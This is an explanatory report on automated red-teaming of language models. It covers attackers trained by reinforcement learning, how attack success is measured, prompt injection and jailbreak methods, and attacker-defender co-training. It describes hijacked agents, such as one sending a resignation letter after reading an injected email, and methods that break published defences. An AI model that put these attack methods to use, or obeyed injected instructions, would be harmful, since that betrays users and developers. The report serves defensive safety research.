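# Automated red-teaming with trained attacker models: how they learn, what they miss and how coverage is measured

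## What a trained attacker is and why developers use one

Automated red-teaming uses one AI system to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this to find weaknesses before outsiders exploit them. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train a language model specifically to attack, and then train the target model to resist the attacks it found.

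*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the US military's Cold War simulations of the 1960s, which were used to anticipate Soviet threats. With language models, red-teamers mostly look for two kinds of failure. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. It is direct when the user types it to override the developer's rules, and indirect when it appears in something the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

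Indirect injection became a pressing problem once models started to work as agents, reading mail, browsing and sending messages on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own browser agent. An attacker plants instructions in an email. When the user later makes an ordinary request for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single input.

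### Attacker, defender and judge

Every system of this kind has three parts. The attacker is a language model that writes the hostile input, the defender is the model that receives it, and the judge determines whether the attack worked. For example, suppose a developer's message gives the defender a PIN, 1234, and tells it never to reveal the PIN. The attacker writes the user's message, and the judge is a few lines of code that search the defender's reply for "1234".

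Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, built a training set at OpenAI from tasks much like this one, which they chose partly because a program can grade them. Jailbreaks can't be graded this way, because no short program can determine whether a reply gives real help with a weapon, for example. The judge has to be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or another language model, and either can be wrong.

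The attacker's policy is the rule, held in its weights, for choosing what to write. In practice, it assigns a probability to every message the attacker might produce. At first, most of that probability may be on blunt requests for the PIN, which the defender refuses. The reward is a number the attacker receives after each try, here 1 if the defender's reply contains the PIN and 0 if it does not.

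Reinforcement learning connects the two. Suppose the attacker writes a hundred messages and three of them get the PIN, all by posing as a check by the system's administrator. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that messages like those three become more likely and the other ninety-seven less likely. The next hundred messages include more fake administrator checks, and perhaps eight succeed. After many such rounds, the attacker has learned a working technique without being shown an example.

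The attacker learns only from the score, so training can find attacks that no person had thought of, but it can also steer the attacker away from real weaknesses. For example, if a defender leaks the PIN 1234 by spelling it out in words, code that searches for "1234" returns 0, and the attacker learns to avoid that approach.

An attacker does not have to be trained. Guo and colleagues used a fixed model without safety guardrails, which proposed a message, saw how the defender responded, and revised the message until its budget of tries ran out. Because its weights never changed, what it worked out on one task did not carry over to the next. Training lets an attacker keep that knowledge. It also seems to teach a skill in attacking that models otherwise lack. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, found that removing a model's safety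 training does not automatically make it a good attacker. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning suits attacks that take many steps and succeed or fail only at the end, and that a trained attacker improves whenever its underlying model does.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two forms that are easy to confuse. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of tries. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked, written ASR@k when each scenario gets k tries. If every message to the PIN-keeper had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of k messages works would be 1 − (1 − 0.005)^k, which is 39% for 100 messages and 99% for 1,000.

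Real results diverge just as widely depending on whether success is counted by attempt or by scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, a less than threefold difference. A developer could truthfully report the Claude result as one successful attempt in 200 or as successful attacks in about a third of scenarios. The second figure is more relevant when an adversary can keep trying.

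The simple formula does not apply directly, because successes cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 faced roughly 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have been broken, but only 13 were. Participants spread their effort unevenly, which explains part of the shortfall, but more likely the model was vulnerable in a few scenarios and resistant in the others. CAISI saw something similar when it repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas practically every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries if each had the same 57% chance per try.

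The competition's success rate also depends on whether all attempts are counted or only those submitted for judging. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

Replaying a list of known attacks is the cheapest way to test a model, and it gives every model the same test, which is why so many published evaluations rely on it. But the list consists of attacks that worked on earlier models, and the developer of a new model may well have trained it on them. Suppose the developer's message gives a model a PIN to keep secret. If the model has learned to distrust anyone posing as an administrator, it will get a perfect score on a list of such attacks, but it may still reveal the PIN to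 someone who asks for a translation of the developer's message.

CAISI measured this effect on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model using one set of tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

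The results of testing with a list of known attacks also depend on which models the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in the competition and replayed them on other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, 0% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A tester using a list collected from weaker models could therefore have found no vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4.5, even though people were breaking it in 13 scenarios.

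The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The paper tests twelve published defences against attacks that adapt to each one. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attack success near zero. Three of the twelve rely on prompting, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on known attacks, four add a separate filter that flags suspicious text, and two add a hidden check that an injection should trigger.

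The group used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on four of the twelve defences. The attacker made five tries per session and saw the response and a score after each one. The training algorithm updated the attacker's weights across many sessions. The attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Its success rate was 98% against RPO, a prompting defence, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the target model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains the target model to resist injections. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, it made the target model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy.

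The other eight faced a search procedure, in which an ordinary language model rewrote earlier attempts, a second model scored the results, and the better candidates seeded the next round, up to 800 queries per scenario. One of these, MetaSecAlign, is itself a specially trained model. Its success rate went from a reported 2% under fixed attacks to 96%. The remaining seven can sit on top of any model. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks, with these results:

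| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
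| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack failed every time even with no defence in place, so a zero there is not evidence that a defence worked. The defences differ slightly under search. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced Gemini's task completion just as much, and the search still succeeded 90% of the time.

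Nasr and colleagues left out of their twelve defences designs that settle an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but because of them it would be too strong to conclude that every defence fails. The study is also better evidence for adapting attacks to the target than for training an attacker, since search with an untrained model broke eight of the twelve defences.

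People in a prize competition still did better than the search. Together they broke all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

### From a research idea to production use

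The idea of training one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Before the question-writer was trained for this task, 3.7% of its questions drew offensive replies, more than 18,000 in total. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's output as the reward, and the rate rose above 40% in the most aggressive setting.

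In that setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the attacker to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew bad replies. Perez and colleagues also noted that a biased attacker neglects some topics and that a flawed classifier misses some failures. They presented the method as a complement to human testing.

Human testing remained the main source of attacks for some time. Later in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks that people had written against Anthropic's models, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and developers came to rely on such collections for safety training. Meanwhile, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, researchers gave trained attackers specific goals, rewarded them for varied attacks, and extended them to long conversations and prompt injection.

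By December 2025 OpenAI was using the method in production. It reported that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had found a new class of injections against its Atlas browser agent, and that it had shipped a retrained agent in response. In July 2026 Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, described a much larger attacker, trained against a changing population of defenders, and disclosed that OpenAI had used its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. OpenAI gave two reasons in the accompanying announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026): existing red-teaming did not scale, and its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests.

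How far a developer can rely on such an attacker depends on what earns it a reward, where it trains and how the developer checks what it missed. If the judge searches only for "1234", the attacker won't learn to look for a PIN written in words. Practice on emails may not prepare it for code. A success rate above 40% in 2022 came mostly from one word, so a high rate doesn't show that an attacker has found many kinds of attack. Technique coverage is one attempt to measure what was missed. It is the share of the kinds of attack in a stated list for which at least one attack worked.

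## How an attacker is trained by reinforcement learning

Most recent work on trained attackers uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method published in 2024 for teaching models mathematics. GRPO has the attacker write several attacks for the same goal and compares their scores. Two older methods need more than this. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs a second network that predicts future reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of outputs labelled better and worse. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) chose GRPO for their prompt-injection attacker, RL-Hammer, because PPO's second network is unstable and takes a lot of compute to train, and because reliable labels for attacks are hard to produce.

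### One training step

Take the defender that keeps a PIN secret. A training step runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a goal, such as getting the PIN, and puts it in the attacker's prompt.
2. The attacker writes a group of attacks on that goal, say 16. It samples each one separately, so they differ.
3. The program places each attack where an adversary could put it, such as the user's message or an email, and the defender responds.
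4. The judge scores each response.
5. The training algorithm compares the 16 scores and adjusts the attacker's weights.

Real systems work on several goals at once. RL-Hammer draws eight goals per step and writes eight attacks for each. Its judge program checks whether the defender took the intended action with the right parameters. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a similar loop that also removes near-duplicate attacks before the update, so that repeats of one phrasing do not fill the training batch.

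### The update

GRPO first turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attack did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attack's reward, m is the group's mean reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of the 16 attacks gets the PIN, the mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The successful attack gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about 3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight had succeeded, each success would have gotten 1 and each failure −1, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

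The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over every token (word or piece of a word) in every attack:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the attacker wrote the attack. Increasing ρA makes the tokens of successful attacks more likely and those of failed attacks less likely. The clip function limits this effect by holding ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2, a common setting. Once a token in a successful attack has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. This limit is useful because a single success among 16 may have been luck. Clipping does nothing on the first pass over a batch, when ρ is still 1. It takes effect only if the algorithm reuses the batch, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do by making two passes.

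The last term penalizes the attacker for drifting from the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the attacker gives every token the same probability as the starting model did, and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty. Bullwinkel and colleagues estimate D for each token as q − ln q − 1, where q is the starting model's probability divided by the current one. If training has raised a token's probability from 10% to 40%, q is 0.25 and the estimate is about 0.64. With their β of 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.064 from the objective.

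In ordinary training, the penalty helps a model keep its general abilities, which an attacker may not need. Wen and colleagues found that even a penalty weight (β) of 0.01 noticeably lowered RL-Hammer's rewards, so they removed the penalty. The attacks stayed readable, but some runs began producing very long, repetitive text. They fixed this by rewarding an attack only if it succeeded and sat between two required markers. When they gave a separate reward for correct format, the attacker learned to get the format right at the expense of the attack.

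### When every attack fails

If all 16 attacks fail to get the PIN, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group is informative as 1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K, where p is the chance that one attack succeeds and K is the group size. With 16 attacks per group, about 52% of groups contain no success when the success rate is 4%, and about 98% contain none when it is 0.1%. Larger groups would reduce that share, but at a 0.1% success rate it would take about 650 attacks per goal to get back to 52%.

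An average success rate can understate the problem. If attacks succeed 40% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the other nine, the average is 4%, but 90% of groups contain no successful attack.

Wen and colleagues had this problem with plain GRPO. Their attacker reached about 60% success against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with no special defence, but stayed near zero against defended models even after long training. People who train models on mathematics can choose easier problems or discard the groups in which every answer got the same score. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, argue that discarding doesn't work against a strong defender because it would remove almost the whole batch.

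### Getting a signal from a strong defender

RL-Hammer gets its training signal by attacking two defenders at once, one easy and one robust. The reward is the fraction of defenders that the attack breaks, so an attack that fools only the easy one earns 0.5. Rewards can therefore differ within a group of attacks even when none of them breaks the robust defender. Training on the easy defender first and then switching to the robust one did not work, because the attacker had already specialised in tricks that the robust one resisted. However, Wen and colleagues had noticed that partway through training on an easy defender, the attacker sometimes found a strategy that worked on both. Joint training rewards such a strategy as soon as it appears.

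An RL-Hammer attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, while one trained on both models succeeded 98% of the time. Adding GPT-5-mini to the training targets produced a 72% success rate against GPT-5. These figures come from InjecAgent, a simple benchmark in which the agent has just two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants used. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of those attacks failed for reasons other than the agent's resistance, since GPT-4o completed only 63% of the same instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, when the researchers gave them openly as the user's own request.

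*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trains an attacker, AutoInject, to learn from failed attacks as well as successful ones. The system keeps the best attack found so far and uses a second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each new attack looks more likely to work. The probability this model assigns to "yes" is a comparison score that forms part of the reward, so eight failed attacks can receive eight different scores. The rest of the reward is 0.7 if the defender carries out the attacker's goal and 0.3 if it also completes the user's task. The comparison score's weight is 0.8 for the first tenth of the query budget and falls in steps to 0.1 by the halfway point.

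AutoInject trains afresh on each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, and it stops after 260 queries or as soon as an attack succeeds without disrupting the user's task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5-nano as the defender, it produced these success rates:

| Version of AutoInject | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison score | 25.0% |
| Without weight updates | 19.4% |
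| Without either | 17.4% |

Removing the comparison score made little difference against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano (95.1% instead of 97.7%), as one would expect if the score helps by filling empty groups. The score is only GPT-4o-mini's guess at what will fool the defender, but early in training it has more weight than a real success. What the attacker learns first therefore depends on how accurate those guesses are.

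Chen and colleagues also tested whether training an attacker works better than search. They rebuilt the search procedure that Nasr and colleagues had used against published defences, and gave it the same small attacker model, scoring model and 260 queries as AutoInject. Against GPT-5-nano, the search succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% for AutoInject. The two methods did about equally well against two small open models. The original search had used a far stronger model and more queries, so the comparison supports training over search only when the attacker is small and queries are limited.

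PISmith, another attacker for prompt injection, changes how the attacker learns from its few successes. The paper identifies two problems with rare success. The first is that GRPO converges on whatever wording happened to succeed, and the attacker's entropy collapses. Entropy measures how widely the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so an attacker with low entropy keeps writing nearly the same thing instead of exploring. The second is that failures dilute the signal from a success. In the example of one success in 16, the failures' advantages add up to −3.87, exactly offsetting the success's advantage, although a failure reveals much less about what would work.

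PISmith addresses the first problem by adding an entropy bonus only when entropy falls below 0.5, because a permanent bonus would push the attacker towards random words. For the second, it multiplies the advantage of each success by 1 + 4 × (0.5 − m) / 0.5 whenever the group's mean reward m is below 0.5. With one success in a group of 16, the multiplier is 4.5, which raises the success's advantage from 3.87 to about 17.4 while each failure's advantage stays at −0.26. Both adjustments shrink as the success rate rises.

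PISmith also drops the drift penalty. This penalty is a KL divergence, which equals the attacker's negative entropy plus a term that keeps the attacker close to its starting model. Penalising negative entropy helps exploration, but the starting model is a general-purpose one with little skill at attacking, so Yin and colleagues kept only the entropy term.

PISmith tested the changes on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model whose developers had trained it to resist injection. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts. Giving successes extra weight raised that to only 9%, the entropy bonus alone raised it to 57%, and both together raised it to 87%. Exploration was the bigger obstacle, since extra weight for successes has no effect until some attacks succeed. RL-Hammer reached 48% on the same tests. On InjecAgent, the two methods scored almost the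 same against this model, with 98% for RL-Hammer and 99% for PISmith.

### Starting on easier defenders

Even these methods fail when the attacker never succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* reports that neither PISmith nor RL-Hammer succeeded once against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models from 2026, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks. The paper's remedy is a curriculum in which the attacker first trains against a defender it can sometimes beat, then continues training against a harder one. It uses the same goals and PISmith's learning algorithm throughout.

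The choice of stepping stones made an enormous difference, as these ASR@10 figures show:

| Order of training | Against GPT-5.6-Luna | Against GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Final defender only (PISmith) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was too weak to be useful preparation for Luna, as was the easy defender that Wen and colleagues trained on first in RL-Hammer. *Climbing the Hill* recommends freezing the attacker after each stage, testing it on the candidate defenders, and moving to the most robust one against which it succeeds at least occasionally. This check takes far less compute than a failed training run. A 0% result from an attacker trained directly against a strong defender is weak evidence of safety, because here the same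 small attacker model, with the same learning algorithm, went from 0% to 93.8% when trained in stages.

The methods so far train the attacker to raise its average success rate, but a red-teamer with 120 tries may need only one to work. *Red-TTT* (2026) therefore rewards the best attack in a batch instead of the average, and keeps updating the attacker's weights while it works on a particular jailbreak goal. With 120 attacks per goal, it reached an average success rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for an attacker with fixed weights.

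### Conversations and separate rewards

Many jailbreaks take several messages, and a jailbreak can succeed partially. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their training method, AdvGRPO, to account for both. Its attacker writes a message, reads the defender's reply and writes the next message, for up to three turns in training. An earlier system, SEMA, wrote all its messages in advance, so it could not adjust to the replies.

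When an attack takes several messages, it can be unclear how much each one contributed to the result. If the judge scored only the outcome, a message that drew a refusal would receive the same reward as the one that eventually worked. AdvGRPO scores every reply separately and treats each turn as its own training example. However, an opening message that only sets up later ones may receive little reward, even if the later success depended on it. A second score partly compensates for this by rating the whole series of messages, including how well they escalate.

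GPT-4.1 judges each reply, rating from 0 to 10 how closely it matches the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The first reward is a × (c + d) / 200. A reply rated 10, 7 and 7 gets 0.7, while one unrelated to the goal gets 0 however detailed it is. The second reward measures how faithful the attacker's own writing is to the goal, how well it uses the assigned strategy and how coherent it is, so it can guide the attacker even when every attack fails. Models that reason before writing often recognise the task as adversarial and refuse it in their reasoning, so these attackers get a third reward that drops to zero when that happens.

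Adding the rewards together before computing advantages would let the reward that varies most dominate. Suppose four attacks score 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8 for the defender's replies, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for their writing, which has half the weight. The two successful attacks would then get advantages of 0.94 and 1.06, so the difference in writing would have little effect. AdvGRPO instead computes an advantage for each reward within the group, adds those using the same weights, and rescales the result across the batch. If these four attacks were the whole batch, the two successful ones would get advantages of 0.45 and 1.34.

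Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers against GPT-4.1 and tested them on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The table shows success rates against GPT-4.1 for attackers that were all built on Qwen2.5-14B. Test conversations could last up to five turns.

| Attacker | AdvBench, one message | HarmBench, one message | AdvBench, conversation | HarmBench, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
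| Original model | 23.3% | 33.0% | 59.1% | 60.0% |
| Refusals removed | 22.5% | 25.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| AdvGRPO | 79.1% | 79.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| SEMA | – | – | 92.5% | 84.5% |

A separate classifier scored these tests, so the attacker's high scores can't come merely from exploiting the judge used in its training. AdvGRPO's advantage over SEMA is less certain because each did better on one set of requests.

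The model stripped of its refusals did slightly worse than the original in all four columns. Other stripped models did worse still, with a version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeding at most about 14% of the time and a version of GPT-4o about 12% in conversation. The GPT-4o version improved to 46% on AdvBench and 36% on HarmBench when it followed Crescendo, an existing method that escalates gradually over a conversation, so it had evidently been willing to attack but lacked a strategy. For reasoning models, the first problem can be unwillingness to attack. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded at most 0.5% of the time before training, and 71% to 79% of the time afterwards with a single message.

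### Trying an attack before committing to it

The attacker that OpenAI built to test its Atlas browser agent gets much of its information before it receives any reward. While reasoning about what to write, it can send a draft injection to a simulator. The simulator runs the defender as if it had encountered the injection and returns a full record of the defender's reasoning and actions. The attacker can see, for example, whether the defender overlooked the instruction, recognised it as hostile, or began to follow it and then stopped. It can revise the draft and rerun the simulation several times before committing to a final attack.

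This feedback is useful when success is rare, because a failed draft returns a detailed explanation as well as a reward of zero. It is especially useful for the attacks OpenAI wants to find, which can take tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI does not reveal the defender's full reasoning to outside users, and it regards its attacker's access to that reasoning as an advantage over real adversaries. This access also makes the results harder to interpret, because an attack found this way shows that a weakness exists but is little evidence of how long an outsider would take to find it.

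GPT-Red, OpenAI's later and larger attacker, has a similar tool that can return the defender's actions, the probabilities of the tokens the defender produced, and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can also write and run code to generate variations on an attack. Wallace and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps an attacker whose weights stay fixed. Against a GPT-5-series defender, repeatedly refining one attack succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

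## How attacker and defender are trained against each other

The attackers in the previous section trained against defenders whose weights stayed fixed. Once an attacker finds a weakness, the developer can train the defender to resist it, run the attacker against the improved defender, and repeat. Co-training updates both models, either in turn or at the same time. Many papers call it self-play, even when the attacker and defender are separate models.

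The usual mathematical statement is a minimax problem. Let J(A, D) be the success rate of attacker A against defender D. The developer wants the defender against which even the best attacker does badly:

min over D of [ max over A of J(A, D) ]

Training an attacker against a fixed defender deals only with the part in brackets. Solving the whole problem exactly would mean fully training a new attacker for every defender the developer might consider, which would take far too much computation. Co-training instead improves each model a little against the other's current version. This shortcut can fail even in a very small game.

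### Two attacks and two guards

Take the defender that keeps a PIN secret. Suppose the attacker has two kinds of attack, posing as an administrator and asking for a translation of the developer's message. The defender can guard against only one of them at a time. The attack's chance of success depends on whether the guard matches:

| | Guard against impersonation | Guard against translation |
|---|---|---|
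| Attacker poses as administrator | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attacker asks for translation | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If each side in turn makes its best response to the other's last move, the two can cycle without ever settling. For example, an attacker that poses as an administrator might succeed 70% of the time while the defender guards against translation. The defender switches to guarding against impersonation, and success falls to 10%. The attacker switches to translation, and success returns to 70%. The defender goes back to guarding against translation, the attacker goes back to impersonation, and the cycle repeats. A developer who measures right after a defender update will see a 10% success rate, but an adversary who switches attacks will succeed 70% of the time.

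The cycle has a stable point in its middle, where each side uses its two options equally often. If the defender chooses each guard half the time, either attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. If the attacker chooses each attack half the time, its success rate is also 0.4 against either guard. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so this pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, and 0.4 is the value of the game. The defender's mixture also solves the minimax problem, since the attacker could beat any uneven mixture more than 40% of the time by using the attack that is guarded against less often.

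Suppose a third kind of attack, such as asking for a poem whose lines encode the PIN, works 90% of the time against either guard. If the attacker's starting model is so unlikely to write this attack that it never does, the attack never earns a reward and the defender never trains on it. The cycle runs as before, and the equal mixture still has a value of 0.4. The training record would be the same if the third attack never worked.

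Unlike the defender in the game, a real defender can often learn both guards at once. It will cycle only to the extent that training on new attacks weakens its resistance to old ones.

### Early multi-round systems

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained an attacker and a defender against each other for four rounds. Both started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples. In each round the attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. A safety model scored the defender's answers. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, and answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness became training examples for the defender.

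The share of unsafe answers developed as follows:

| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written by the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Fixed test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

In the second round, the attacker did slightly better against the defender, even though the defender was improving on the fixed test. By the fourth round, the attacker's prompts failed so often that they no longer supplied enough training data, and Ge and colleagues stopped. They suspected that further progress would need other attack methods or human red-teamers. The safety model that selected the training examples also produced the scores in the table. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on the fixed test, where the share of answers they rated unsafe fell from 17.2% to 8.0%.

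Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) addressed cycling in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They treated red-teaming as a conversation game between populations of attackers and defenders, and looked for a mixture of models on each side that approximates a Nash equilibrium. One of their methods was fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s in which each side responds to the average of the other's past moves. In the PIN game, an attacker responding to past play by both guards gains little by specialising, and each side's average approaches the equal mixture even though its individual moves keep changing.

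*CoER* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection by training the attacker and defender against current and past opponents. Neither remedy helps with an attack that no attacker in the population tries.

### One model in both roles, or two models

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The model first receives attacker instructions and a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. It rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look dangerous. It then receives defender instructions and answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.

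A classifier called WildGuard then determines whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender earns a reward for a harmless response, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts when it does the opposite. The attacker's main reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. Small additional rewards encourage both roles to use the right format and the attacker to keep the intent of the seed request.

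Because the attacker and defender share weights but receive opposite rewards, the training algorithm computes advantages separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical. Sharing the weights saves memory, but self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training only the defender.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. OpenAI also separates the roles, to keep GPT-Red's attacking skill out of its publicly available models.

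AdvGame learns from comparisons instead of scores, because judge models are better at choosing between two responses than at rating one consistently. For each seed request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two versions by those picks, so the attacker has to beat the better of the defender's two answers. DPO updates both models using the winners and losers of these comparisons.

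Paulus and colleagues also rejected zero-sum rewards. If the attacker won whenever the defender did badly, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a rewrite of a harmful seed or deflects a rewrite of a harmless one. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

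The paper tested which parts of the design mattered, using Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. These are success rates on three collections of jailbreaks, including DAN, a set of "Do Anything Now" prompts that people shared online.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no AdvGame training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
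| Attacker learns format only | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores responses singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the full system, the attacks and responses used for training come from a moving average of each model's recent weights, so each side faces an opponent that changes gradually. Removing the average (last row) did far more damage than leaving the attacker untrained. Training the attacker roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak, but most of the improvement in this experiment came from training the defender and keeping that training stable.

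A version of AdvGame that used GRPO was unstable and produced a weaker defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues later made GRPO work for co-training. Their method, AdvGRPO, also uses two models, but it alternates between them, freezing one while the other trains for ten steps. The attacker first trains alone against a fixed defender, so it is already skilled when co-training begins. The attacker's main reward depends on how far the defender's response serves the harmful goal, and the defender's reward on an attack is one minus that reward.

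### What an equilibrium would guarantee

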